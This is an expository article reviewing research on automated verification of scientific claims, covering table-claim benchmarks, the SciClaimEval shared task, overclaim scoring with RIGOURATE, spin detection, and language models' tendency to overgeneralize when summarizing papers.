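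Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues expected to reduce mistaken verdicts by adding a second, older model that judges one sentence at a time. If the two models disagreed, the combined system answered "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 correct ones. When the two models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but they agreed on less than a third of the claims. The older model was right only 37% of the time on its own, so its disagreement was a poor reason to change a verdict.

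### From the cells of a table to a verdict

*Table-Text Alignment* (Ho, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier datasets for checking claims against scientific tables. For SEM-TAB-FACTS, from 2021, crowd workers wrote simplified claims about the tables, and systems had to judge each claim and find the relevant cells. SciTab, from 2023, has 1,224 claims about tables in computer science papers. The supported claims are sentences from the papers. A language model wrote the refuted claims and the claims that the tables give too little information to judge, and people checked what the model wrote.

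Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, tried to improve performance by training models to reason in small steps. A model interprets the claim and divides it into sub-questions. For each one, it finds the cells it needs, makes a comparison or calculation, and records the result. It then combines the results into a verdict. The researchers trained several models on 350 worked examples about machine-learning tables.

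The researchers who built SciAtomicBench, a set of 2,568 claims about tables in machine learning, materials science, medicine and finance, tested the models on it and on SciTab. In the abstract, they write that their model "outperforms GPT-4o's chain-of-thought method", in which GPT-4o is prompted to reason step by step before it answers. That claim can be checked against their own results in the table, which gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model they single out in the introduction.

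| Test set | Trained 7B model (%) | GPT-4o, step by step (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTab | 59.24 | 55.07 | +4.17 |
| Machine learning | 80.63 | 90.25 | −9.62 |
| Materials science | 75.93 | 85.80 | −9.87 |
| Medicine | 73.31 | 81.52 | −8.21 |
| Finance | 85.70 | 85.70 | 0.00 |

We interpret "outperforms" as "has higher accuracy than". Because the sentence doesn't include a test set, readers will assume it applies to the tests in the paper.

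**Cell selection.** The checker needs the accuracy of both models on all five test sets, which makes ten cells.

**Arithmetic.** Subtracting GPT-4o's accuracy from the trained model's gives one win, one tie and three losses. The mean difference is −4.71 points.

The table does not support the claim as written, but it does support Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim in the introduction that their model outperforms GPT-4o on SciTab.

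None of the other models they trained beat GPT-4o on machine learning, materials science or medicine either. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on those tests because it wrote the claims, which people then checked. That might help explain the losses, but it doesn't show that the trained models are better.

In this example, the verdict depends on which table cells the checker uses. A checker that looked only at the SciTab row would correctly calculate a lead of 4.17 points and accept the abstract's claim. Its numbers would all be genuine and belong to the right model and test, but it would reach the wrong verdict because it left out the other four rows.

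### Right labels, wrong cells

Ho and colleagues' alignment study tested whether models that give the right verdict also find the right table cells. Four of the researchers went through the 868 SciTab claims labelled as supported or refuted, discarded unclear claims, tables with missing values and other unsuitable cases, and marked the smallest set of cells needed to settle each of the remaining 372 claims. A second annotator repeated the marking for 137 claims, and the two sets of cells matched with an F1 of 78.0.

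To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4o on only 100 claims. It labelled them well, with a macro-F1 of up to 88.4, but scored at most 34.8 for selecting cells. The best model at selecting cells, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 50.8. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it labelled 88 of the claims correctly but never chose exactly the cells that the annotators had marked. For 58 of the 100 claims, it gave the right label while scoring below 50 on cell selection.

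These results do not prove that GPT-4o was guessing. It had to give each cell's row and column number, so it may have found the right value but miscounted its position. Ho and colleagues also accept that some claims have more than one valid line of reasoning. Still, a reviewer checking GPT-4o's verdict against the cells it listed would often have looked at the wrong cells.

The researchers also gave four models the cells the annotators had identified, along with the table. This raised the smallest Llama model's macro-F1 from 53.2 to 63.0, which suggests that some of its errors came from failing to find the right cells. Qwen 2.5 72B's score fell slightly, from 83.5 to 81.9.

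GPT-4o's score of 88 also casts some doubt on the one test that Zhang and colleagues' model won, because they measured GPT-4o's accuracy on SciTab at only 55%. Ho and colleagues had removed more than half of the claims, which may explain much of the difference. But prompts and table formats can also affect the score, so a four-point lead over that baseline is weak evidence that the trained model is better.

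Using the smallest set of table cells works well for checking a specific claim, such as "A scored 3.5 points higher than B on Questions". For a general claim, it can hide the problem, because the cells that make the claim look true may not be the ones that show its limits.

### Changing the table instead of the sentence

In all these datasets, someone had to produce the refuted claims, and a model can sometimes identify them from their wording alone. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the claims unchanged and altering the evidence.

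They collected 180 papers in machine learning, natural language processing and medicine, and extracted sentences from paragraphs that mention a table or figure. Eleven annotators, all graduate students or researchers, compared each sentence with its table or figure and chose one of four labels:

- "Supported", if the evidence clearly supports the claim.
- "Subjectively Supported", if the claim contains a term such as "large margin" or "competitive" that the annotator cannot verify.
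- "Unsupported", if the evidence does not support the claim.
- "Skip", if the sentence is purely descriptive or faulty, or the annotator lacks the knowledge to judge it.

If the label was "Supported", the annotator then edited the evidence so that it no longer supported the claim. In tables, annotators mostly changed values, but they also swapped the names of rows or columns. In figures, they swapped legends, flipped graphs or added false data points. The claim is an authentic sentence that stays the same in both versions, so a system cannot use its wording to identify the version.

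The researchers later removed some faulty examples, leaving 1,633. Each pairs a claim with one version of its evidence, which supports the claim in 863 examples and does not in the other 770. For 93 of the supported claims, there is no altered version of the evidence because the annotators could not find an edit that was both logical and challenging.

Ho and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, *pair accuracy*. A system gets credit for a claim only if it accepts the claim with the original evidence and rejects it with the altered evidence. Random guessing would get about half of single examples right, but would get both versions right only a quarter of the time. A system that always answered "supported" would have an accuracy of 52% on the test set and a pair accuracy of zero.

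In the first experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best pair accuracy on the test examples, at 60.6%. It did better with tables (65.6%) than with figures (53.3%).

### Why the winners scored 98.1%

SciClaimEval then became a shared task at NTCIR-19, an evaluation campaign in which research teams attempt the same problems. In the main part, systems decided whether a table or figure supported a claim. In a second part, they received both versions of the evidence and chose the one that supported the claim. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 teams submitted 177 sets of results. The table shows some of the scores from the main part.

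| System | Used both versions of the evidence? | Accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | Yes | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Bonn-Juelich Informatics | Yes, with some human review | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| Black Socks | Yes | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| University of Southampton | Yes | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| VerifyAI | No | 85.3 | 72.2 |
| Organizers' baseline | No | 79.4 | 61.1 |

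The test data included both versions of each table or figure, exactly one of which supported the claim. A system could therefore compare the two and label the better fit "supported" and the other "refuted". The top six teams took advantage of this. The rules did not forbid it, and the organizers describe it as a shortcoming of their design.

Checking a claim is easier when a system can compare the original table with an altered one. Suppose the claim about the invented classifiers A and B is "A scored higher than B on all three datasets", and an annotator has changed B's score on Questions from 76.0% to 81.0%. A system given only the altered table has to find six scores and compare them in three pairs. If it also has the original, it can find the one cell that differs and choose the value that fits the claim better. A reviewer has only the table in the paper, so can't make this comparison.

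Both leading teams also reported their pair accuracy on the development examples without this information. SciTrue's fell from 95.7% to 74.4%, and Bonn-Juelich's from 94.3% to 82.7%. SciTrue's 74.4% came from Claude Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2%. Both models are much newer than o4-mini, so there has been progress on single claims, but far less than a score of 98.1% suggests.

On the test set, TakasuLab had the best system that judged each example alone, with a pair accuracy of 73.8%. That may look poor beside its accuracy of 86.5%, but simple arithmetic connects the two figures. If a system is right 86.5% of the time and its errors on the two versions of a claim are unrelated, it will get both right about 75% of the time:

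0.865 × 0.865 ≈ 0.75

TakasuLab's accuracy corresponds to 122 wrong verdicts on 906 examples, and its pair accuracy to failures on 113 of 432 pairs. Each failed pair contains at least one wrong verdict, so at most nine pairs can contain two. In the other failed pairs, at least 104 of them, the system accepted both versions of the claim or rejected both, so the annotator's edit did not change its verdict.

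A system that always gives the two examples in a pair opposite labels gets both right or both wrong, so its pair accuracy stays close to its accuracy on individual examples. The University of Southampton's system scored 12 points higher than TakasuLab's on pair accuracy, although it was slightly less accurate on individual examples (85.9% against 86.5%). The ranking therefore exaggerates the difference between teams that used the pairs and teams that did not. Accuracy on individual examples is the fairer comparison, and SciTrue still leads TakasuLab by 11.5 points on that measure.

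The organizers conclude that checking a single claim remains an open problem, but people did not do much better than TakasuLab. Ho and colleagues tested four annotators, two on 45 examples with tables and two on 35 with figures. The annotators' average macro-F1 was 87.9 for tables and 89.6 for figures, compared with TakasuLab's 86.5 on the much larger test set. Ho and colleagues don't report pair accuracy for people, but squaring the annotators' scores suggests about 77% to 80%. The organizers describe most of the mismatches as relatively easy for humans to find, so some of the annotators' errors may come from carelessness or ambiguous examples.

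No kind of edit was hardest for every team. Bonn-Juelich, for example, made only three mistakes on tables but did much worse on figures in which annotators had swapped one graph for another. In the second part of the task, the best system was right 98.4% of the time, but nearly all submissions tended to favour whichever version of the evidence came first.

Even an accuracy of 86.5% would produce many false alarms in practice, because nearly half of the test examples are mismatches and real papers probably contain far fewer. Suppose a paper makes 100 claims about its tables, five of which are wrong, and a system is 86.5% accurate on both right and wrong claims. It would flag about four of the five wrong claims and about 13 of the 95 right ones. The author or reviewer would have to check about 17 flagged claims to find four errors.

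### Which claims the tests leave out

Someone looking for overclaims would want to test systems on sentences like "A beats B by a large margin". SciClaimEval separates such sentences under the label "Subjectively Supported", and its annotators edited the evidence only for claims they had labelled "Supported". Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid vague expressions when it wrote claims for SciAtomicBench. In the alignment study, Ho and colleagues list adjectives such as "substantial" among the sources of ambiguity that hindered verification.

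This is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but researchers can learn almost nothing from a high score about how a system handles exaggeration. To measure this, they need graded judgements from several people, like those James and colleagues collected.

Annotators can mislabel claims that overstate their scope. Suppose an annotator sees "A outperforms B on text classification" beside a table of results on three datasets. If she reads the phrase as shorthand for those three, she'll label the claim "Supported". She might then raise B's scores until B wins. To score the point, a system would have to accept the claim with the original table and reject it with the altered one. A stricter system that rejected it both times, because three datasets are too few, would not score.

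Altering the table tests whether a system can recognize a contradiction. To test whether it can recognize a claim that is too strong for the evidence, researchers could keep the table fixed and vary the claim, from "on these three datasets" to "on text classification" to "on language tasks", and have experts decide which versions the evidence supports. They could also remove a dataset from the table, which would leave the general claim with less support without making it false. SciClaimEval's annotators could add and remove rows and columns, but they were looking for edits that left the claim unsupported, and few of them added or removed any.

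Each SciClaimEval claim comes with one table or figure, its caption and sometimes text from the paper. A system can't tell from this evidence whether the authors left out a result or failed to measure a rival. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the system can compare a claim with the evidence the authors chose to present.

Ho and colleagues say it is unclear how often mismatches like theirs occur in published papers. For future versions of the task, they plan to withhold the paired evidence, include cited papers as sources, and either use finer labels than "supported" and "refuted" or change the form of the task.

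In their 2022 SciFact-Open paper, Wadden and colleagues suggested that a system could rewrite a claim to fit the evidence as well as label it. They released 91 revised claims for others to use in developing such systems. In the hospital example, an annotator changed "better care" to "better gynecological cancer care", which shows readers where the original wording was too broad. But the revised claim is still too broad, because the quoted evidence is about how long patients survived, and care includes more than that.

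## Can software measure how overstated a claim is?

The revised claim about teaching hospitals, "better gynecological cancer care", overstates the evidence less than the original, "better care". A checker limited to fixed labels might well give both claims the same label, so an editor with time to query only one sentence would not know which to choose. A graded score could rank the two claims by how much they overstate the evidence.

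### Measures of certainty, exaggeration and spin

Some early measures used only a claim's wording. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, modelled how certain a sentence about a scientific finding sounds, both overall and in particular respects. How certain a claim sounds is not enough to show that it is overstated, because "we prove" is the right phrase in a paper that contains a proof.

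Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, built a system to detect whether a press release made a stronger causal claim than the abstract of the study it described. No standard test set of paired press releases and abstracts existed, so the researchers assembled one from earlier expert labels, according to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), which includes the same work. They called the task very challenging and advised caution in using the models. Because the method takes the abstract as its standard, it can't detect exaggeration in the abstract itself.

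*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 findings from papers with news reports or tweets about them. In one pair, a finding about fathers and adolescents became a statement about parents and kids. The researchers trained models to recognize a finding's causal content and certainty, and to judge which of two versions was more general. Each task had three possible labels. The best macro-F1 scores, averaged over five training runs, were 0.57 for causality, 0.59 for certainty and 0.47 for generality. The paper's introduction gives 0.57 for generality, probably from the best single run.

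In medicine, researchers have built tools to detect spin, meaning reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. DeSpin, from 2020, divides the problem into smaller tasks, such as comparing the main outcome a trial set out to measure with the one it reported. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested small language models on this comparison. They had to distinguish, for example, "pain" from "pain severity and knee range of motion". A vote of three models had an F1 of 0.78 for recognizing matching outcomes. Older models trained for the task had scored 0.87 to 0.90, though on data that still contained duplicates.

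### How RIGOURATE scores a claim

James and colleagues built RIGOURATE to compare a paper's abstract and introduction with the rest of the paper. They collected 872 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences, 659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS, along with their public peer reviews. To reduce the effect of reviewers' differing opinions, they kept only papers to which every reviewer had given the same overall score. Eight language models, five of which can read images, then labelled the papers in three steps:

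1. They identified the sentences in the abstract and introduction that make an original claim central to the paper. A majority vote produced 10,641 claims.
2. They picked out the sentences, tables and figures in the body that support each claim.
3. They scored each claim against its evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model scored it once from the paper alone and again with each peer review.

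Manual checks found that the models had classified over 98% of 200 sentences correctly, and over 91% of 100 pairs of claims and evidence.

The researchers used these labels to train two kinds of model. A retriever ranks the passages in a paper by how likely they are to support a claim. They trained it on passages labelled as supporting or not supporting, with captions in place of images. A scorer takes a claim and its evidence and returns a score with a short explanation. They trained it on every individual score, about 25 per claim. For the 1,063 test claims, they used the average score as the right answer. They trained only on ICLR papers, to see whether the models would also work on papers from NeurIPS.

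Training improved the retrievers, but the best one still missed many supporting passages. Its mean average precision, which rewards placing supporting passages near the top, rose from 45.9 to 54.2 out of 100. The best model without this training scored 47.6. Even a random order would score a little over 40, because about 40% of the test passages were labelled as supporting. The trained retriever's top 20 passages contained 48% of the supporting ones. If the retriever misses the passage that justifies a claim, the scorer may wrongly judge the claim to be overstated.

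To test the scorer, the researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures how closely two sets of scores match. For model scores x and reference scores y, it is

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The last term lowers the CCC when a model consistently scores too high or too low. Suppose three claims have reference scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every score is too high by the same amount, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is still 1, but the CCC is only 0.57.

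| Scorer | CCC | Pearson correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (high), not trained for the task | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B, not trained for the task | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.153 |

After training, the small Qwen model ranked claims better than much larger models, and images helped. But its average error was almost the same as Ovis2-34B's. An error of 0.15 can move a claim's score from 0.42 to 0.57, so any cut-off near the middle of the scale would misclassify many claims.

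### One finding in four wordings

The trained Qwen scorer produced the scores in James and colleagues' case study on embeddings. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and the one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The researchers also tried two wordings of intermediate strength.

One version described a "consistent" movement of the embeddings towards the centre, "which clarifies under-represented regions", and scored 0.6. According to the scorer's explanation, the evidence showed only a trend, which did not justify "consistent", and did not directly support the part about under-represented regions. The other version described the same movement, "with more areas now better defined", and scored 0.2. According to the explanation for that score, the evidence did show better-defined areas.

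The four scores fall in the order the researchers intended, but the explanations for these two are hard to reconcile. Both versions claim that poorly defined parts of the space became clearer, yet the scorer rejected that claim in one wording and accepted it in the other, given the same evidence.

The retrieved evidence raises two further problems. One passage is the original authors' own statement that the movement makes the space "more defined", so an exaggeration repeated in the body of a paper could count as evidence for itself. Another passage reports that the embeddings move further from the centre if the temperature, a training setting, is too low, so the version that scored 0.2 is false under some conditions. The scorer's output mentioned that this version left out temperature, but treated the omission as a minor exaggeration.

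The scores may also depend heavily on vocabulary. Using Pei and Jurgens's measure, James and colleagues found that claims with higher overstatement scores contained more words such as "guaranteed" and "fully". Such words often signal exaggeration, but the researchers don't report how well a scorer does when it sees only the claim, so it is unclear how much the evidence contributes to the scores. The SciFact researchers ran this kind of test on their own data.

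### What the scores measure

The scorer learned to predict the assessments of eight language models. To compare those assessments with human judgement, James and colleagues asked two evaluators with PhD-level training to rate 30 claims from 1 to 5. The researchers divided the 0-to-1 scale into five equal parts and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.62, which they call substantial.

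This evidence is encouraging but limited. Thirty claims are about 0.3% of the total, too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also don't report how well the two evaluators agreed, so readers can't tell whether 0.62 is close to the best one could expect. The figure also describes the labels, which the trained scorer reproduces imperfectly.

The peer reviews brought human judgement into the labels but changed them little. Including a review raised the average score by 0.028, although there were larger movements in both directions, with 51% of scores rising and 33% falling. Scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79, so the labels still largely reflect the models' own reading of the paper.

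James and colleagues suggest that the reviews calibrated the scores. With a review, 73% of the claims that had scored below 0.3 without one moved up, and 79% of those that had scored above 0.7 moved down. But scoring the claims a second time could produce this pattern even if the reviews had no effect, because extreme scores are partly due to chance and a repeat score tends to be closer to the middle. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the reviews by having the models score each claim again without a review, or with a review of a different paper.

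The results support using the scorer to rank claims in machine-learning papers for a person to check. They don't justify reading a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of an overclaim, or as twice the exaggeration of 0.3. James and colleagues say that a high score should prompt closer human review and not be grounds for rejection.

*RIGOURATE* does not report a separate test on AI-written papers, and there are two reasons to expect worse results on them. First, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models acting as reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written in a style typical of such models. If RIGOURATE's eight labelling models have a similar bias, they may be too lenient towards overclaims in that style. Second, RIGOURATE takes the body of the paper as its evidence. If an agent puts a number from the wrong source in a table and repeats it in the abstract, the claim will match its evidence.

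### Detecting spin and being swayed by it

A language model can recognize exaggeration when asked to look for it and still be influenced by it in another task. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and medical researchers had edited the other to remove it. The models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time.

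Yun and colleagues also asked the models to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. On average, the models gave the spun version 3.38 points more than the neutral one. Medical experts who had answered the same question in an earlier study gave it 0.71 points more. Even models that detected spin with over 80% accuracy had a larger gap between the two ratings than the experts did.

One trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The spun version of its abstract stressed a benefit for women with mildly abnormal test results, while the neutral version reported no significant difference overall. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the spun version and 3 for the neutral one. When told to look for spin before answering, it gave ratings of 4 and 2. Across all the models, this instruction reduced the average gap between spun and neutral ratings from 3.38 to 1.14.

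Not all of the original gap is an error, because the editors sometimes changed which results an abstract reported, and the two versions could then justify somewhat different ratings. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

These models are now old, but newer ones also respond to confident wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six other models then reviewed both versions, and all six favoured the confident ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. For 21% of the papers, only the confident version passed the researchers' threshold for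 acceptance, and for 3% only the cautious version did.

The results from Macharla Vasu and colleagues show that the models penalize caution more clearly than they support the researchers' conclusion that the models reward confident rhetoric. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. The cautious versions had also changed much more than the confident ones, with about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals. Some of those hedges slightly altered the meaning. In an example from the researchers' introduction, "preserving" the content became "seeking to preserve" it.

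Other researchers have gotten language models to score papers higher without improving the research. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports that a paper scored higher after the researchers inserted exaggerated statements into it. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of over 500 preprints in which changes to presentation alone raised scores. A high review score from a language model is therefore poor evidence that a paper does not overstate its claims.

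Models do better when they check a specific claim separately. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models answered questions about research proposals and often exaggerated how closely a published paper matched the proposal. When the models checked each paper separately, with the full text if available, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The wrong claims may have been easier to reject because they came from questions that differed more from the published work.

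Researchers can also use a language model to look for spin without asking it about spin. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, had GPT-o1 classify each of 250 cancer trials by whether it had met its main goal, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from the title and whole abstract. Ten trials that had failed were classified as successful from the conclusions but as failed from the title and whole abstract. Six of those conclusions did not mention the main outcome, and two others obscured it. The remaining two were false alarms, because the model had mistaken the control treatment for the new one.

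This method probably misses many cases. Koechli and colleagues examined ten of the roughly 90 failed trials that the model had classified correctly from the conclusions, and found one that reported the main outcome only for a subgroup that had benefited. If one in ten of the 90 had a similar problem, the method missed about as many cases as it found, though a single example is a weak basis for an estimate.

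### How much people disagree

Koechli and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for what counts as spin. Researchers therefore rely on human judgement to evaluate these systems, but people often disagree. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 34 studies that assessed spin in published articles. Of these, 23 used rating forms that their authors devised, and only 11 piloted their forms or tested them for reliability.

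Agreement between raters also depends on the question they are asked. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan and colleagues, 2019) and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, a study of allergy trials, both measured how well raters agreed about spin. *CLAIMCHECK* (2025) measured agreement among experts who classified criticisms in reviews of research papers. The table gives each result as a kappa or an alpha.

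| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Whether a report of a heart trial contains spin | 0.77 |
| *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* | Whether the title or abstract of an allergy trial contains spin | 0.67 |
| *CLAIMCHECK* | Whether a reviewer's criticism is about insufficient evidence | 0.45 |
| Wührl and colleagues | What causal relation a finding states | 0.21 |
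| Wührl and colleagues | Which of two findings is more general | 0.20 |
| *CLAIMCHECK* | Whether a reviewer's criticism is valid | 0.18 |

The medical raters had an easier question because they judged only trials whose main outcome had shown no significant effect, so they knew which result a misleading report would obscure. Machine-learning papers rarely name a main outcome in advance. Training may matter too. Wührl and colleagues used crowdworkers with a relevant degree, most of whom labelled only about a dozen examples for a task.

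### False alarms among 200 claims

As with claims about tables, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose that a set of papers makes 200 claims, of which 20 are overclaims. A checker finds 80% of the overclaims and wrongly flags 10% of the other claims:

- Overclaims flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- Sound claims flagged: 0.10 × 180 = 18

The checker judges 178 of the 200 claims correctly, but only 16 of its 34 flags are right, a precision of 47%. A reviewer who reads only the flagged claims saves reading the other 166 but misses the four overclaims among them.

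Published error rates give somewhat better results. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a language model judged 60 abstracts four times each. It detected every case of spin and wrongly flagged 9% of the abstracts without spin. The table applies these rates, and those from the separate checks in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, to the same 200 claims. Neither study tested a mixture of claims like this one, so the results are only illustrations.

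| Source of the error rates | Overclaims flagged (of 20) | Sound claims flagged (of 180) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 16 | 18 | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Spin in psychiatric abstracts | 20 | 16 | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* | 17 | 11 | 17 of 28 (61%) |

The share of correct flags also depends on how common the problem is. The psychiatric study's model flagged 296 of 663 published abstracts. If its error rates were the same there, about 260 of those flags (88%) would be correct, because spin is much more common in those abstracts than overclaims are in the invented set.

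These calculations assume that everyone agrees on which 20 claims are overclaims. Suppose instead that two experts each mark 20 of the 200. By chance alone, they would have two in common. If their agreement is 0.45, the figure for insufficient evidence in *CLAIMCHECK*, they share about ten:

2 + 0.45 × (20 − 2) ≈ 10

Each expert would therefore confirm only half of the other's choices, which is close to the checker's precision of 47%. Some of the checker's apparent false alarms may be claims that another competent reader would mark. To interpret a checker's precision, readers need to know how often a second expert would confirm the test labels.

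## When do results on a few cases support a general statement?

Readers find scope hard to judge. When Wührl and colleagues asked annotators which of two findings was more general, agreement was only 0.20, not far above chance. One reason is that a writer can widen a claim without using a single word that sounds strong. Take a careful sentence about the invented classifiers A and B, and edit it in steps:

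1. "On Reviews, News and Questions, A scored higher than B, by a mean of 2.0 points."
2. "A scored higher than B, by a mean of 2.0 points."
3. "A scores higher than B."
4. "A improves accuracy."

The first edit removes the datasets. The second removes the figure and changes the past tense to the present, and the third removes B. None of them adds a word like "guaranteed" or "fully". James and colleagues found such words more often in claims with high overstatement scores.

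The last sentence is a *generic*, a present-tense generalization about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "most". Generics are hard to refute because they are ambiguous. "Children like sweets" could be about some, most or all children, and one child who dislikes sweets doesn't make it false. Likewise, a dataset on which B is more accurate would not clearly refute "A improves accuracy".

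DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined 1,149 articles published in psychology journals in 2015 and 2016. They found that 89% of the articles described results using generics, which are statements about a whole category, while 73% did not mention the participants' race. Callanan told UC Santa Cruz (2019) that the problem is the difference between "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" and "What 5-year-olds do".

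The researchers also showed findings to 1,578 online workers and undergraduates, who judged the generic versions more important. A generic version can differ only in tense. In an example from TheScienceBreaker's *how scientists communicate*, people with dysphoria (low mood) "are" rather than "were" less sensitive to positive information.

The 89% figure measures how common generics are. It is not a rate of overclaiming, because some generics are supported by plenty of evidence.

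### Who reads a generic broadly

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied whether specialists read a sentence like "A outperforms B on text classification" as shorthand for a narrower claim. They gave 432 people 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

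Specialists read generics more narrowly than laypeople did. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. Language models read them more broadly. Over 50 runs of the survey per model, ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher.

*Generics in science communication* also reports which wording people and models preferred for a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6% of the people chose a bare generic, but ChatGPT-5 chose one 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "the study suggests", as the people did. These results support the worry that the shorthand stops working when a model summarizes a paper for somebody else.

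### What language models do to scope

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models widen claims when they summarize. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two researchers then coded each original and each summary as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of these:

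- a generic in place of a quantified result
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients"

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, much higher than for the looser question of which finding is more general.

In one of the originals, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

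The most widely quoted result is that the worst three models overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. These percentages come from 100 abstracts in leading medical journals, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. When the prompt was a simple request, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained such a conclusion, and subtracting the original 20 gives 26%. The table shows the same subtraction for four models and three prompts.

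| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

(In their text, Peters and Chin-Yee give LLaMA's range as 69–73%, which leaves out the 56% in their own table.)

Across all models, the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). It made such conclusions more common in every model Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized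 conclusion by 76%.

For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts did not generalize significantly more than the articles did. The models tested on this task (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) did, and the study's abstract describes their summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations.

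That phrase overstates the result, because 4.85 is an odds ratio. When an outcome is common, odds ratios grow much faster than the shares behind them. LLaMA's summaries of abstracts had an odds ratio of about 39, but the shares were 89% for the summaries and 20% for the medical abstracts, a ratio of about 4.5. The models were clearly worse than the experts, but by less than a factor of five.

The rates may not carry over to other fields either. The study also included 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 contained generalized conclusions, and 88 of these were multidisciplinary and 20 were medical. A model can hardly widen conclusions that are already generalized. Machine-learning abstracts are full of sentences like "our method improves accuracy", so they probably resemble the multidisciplinary abstracts more than the medical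 ones.

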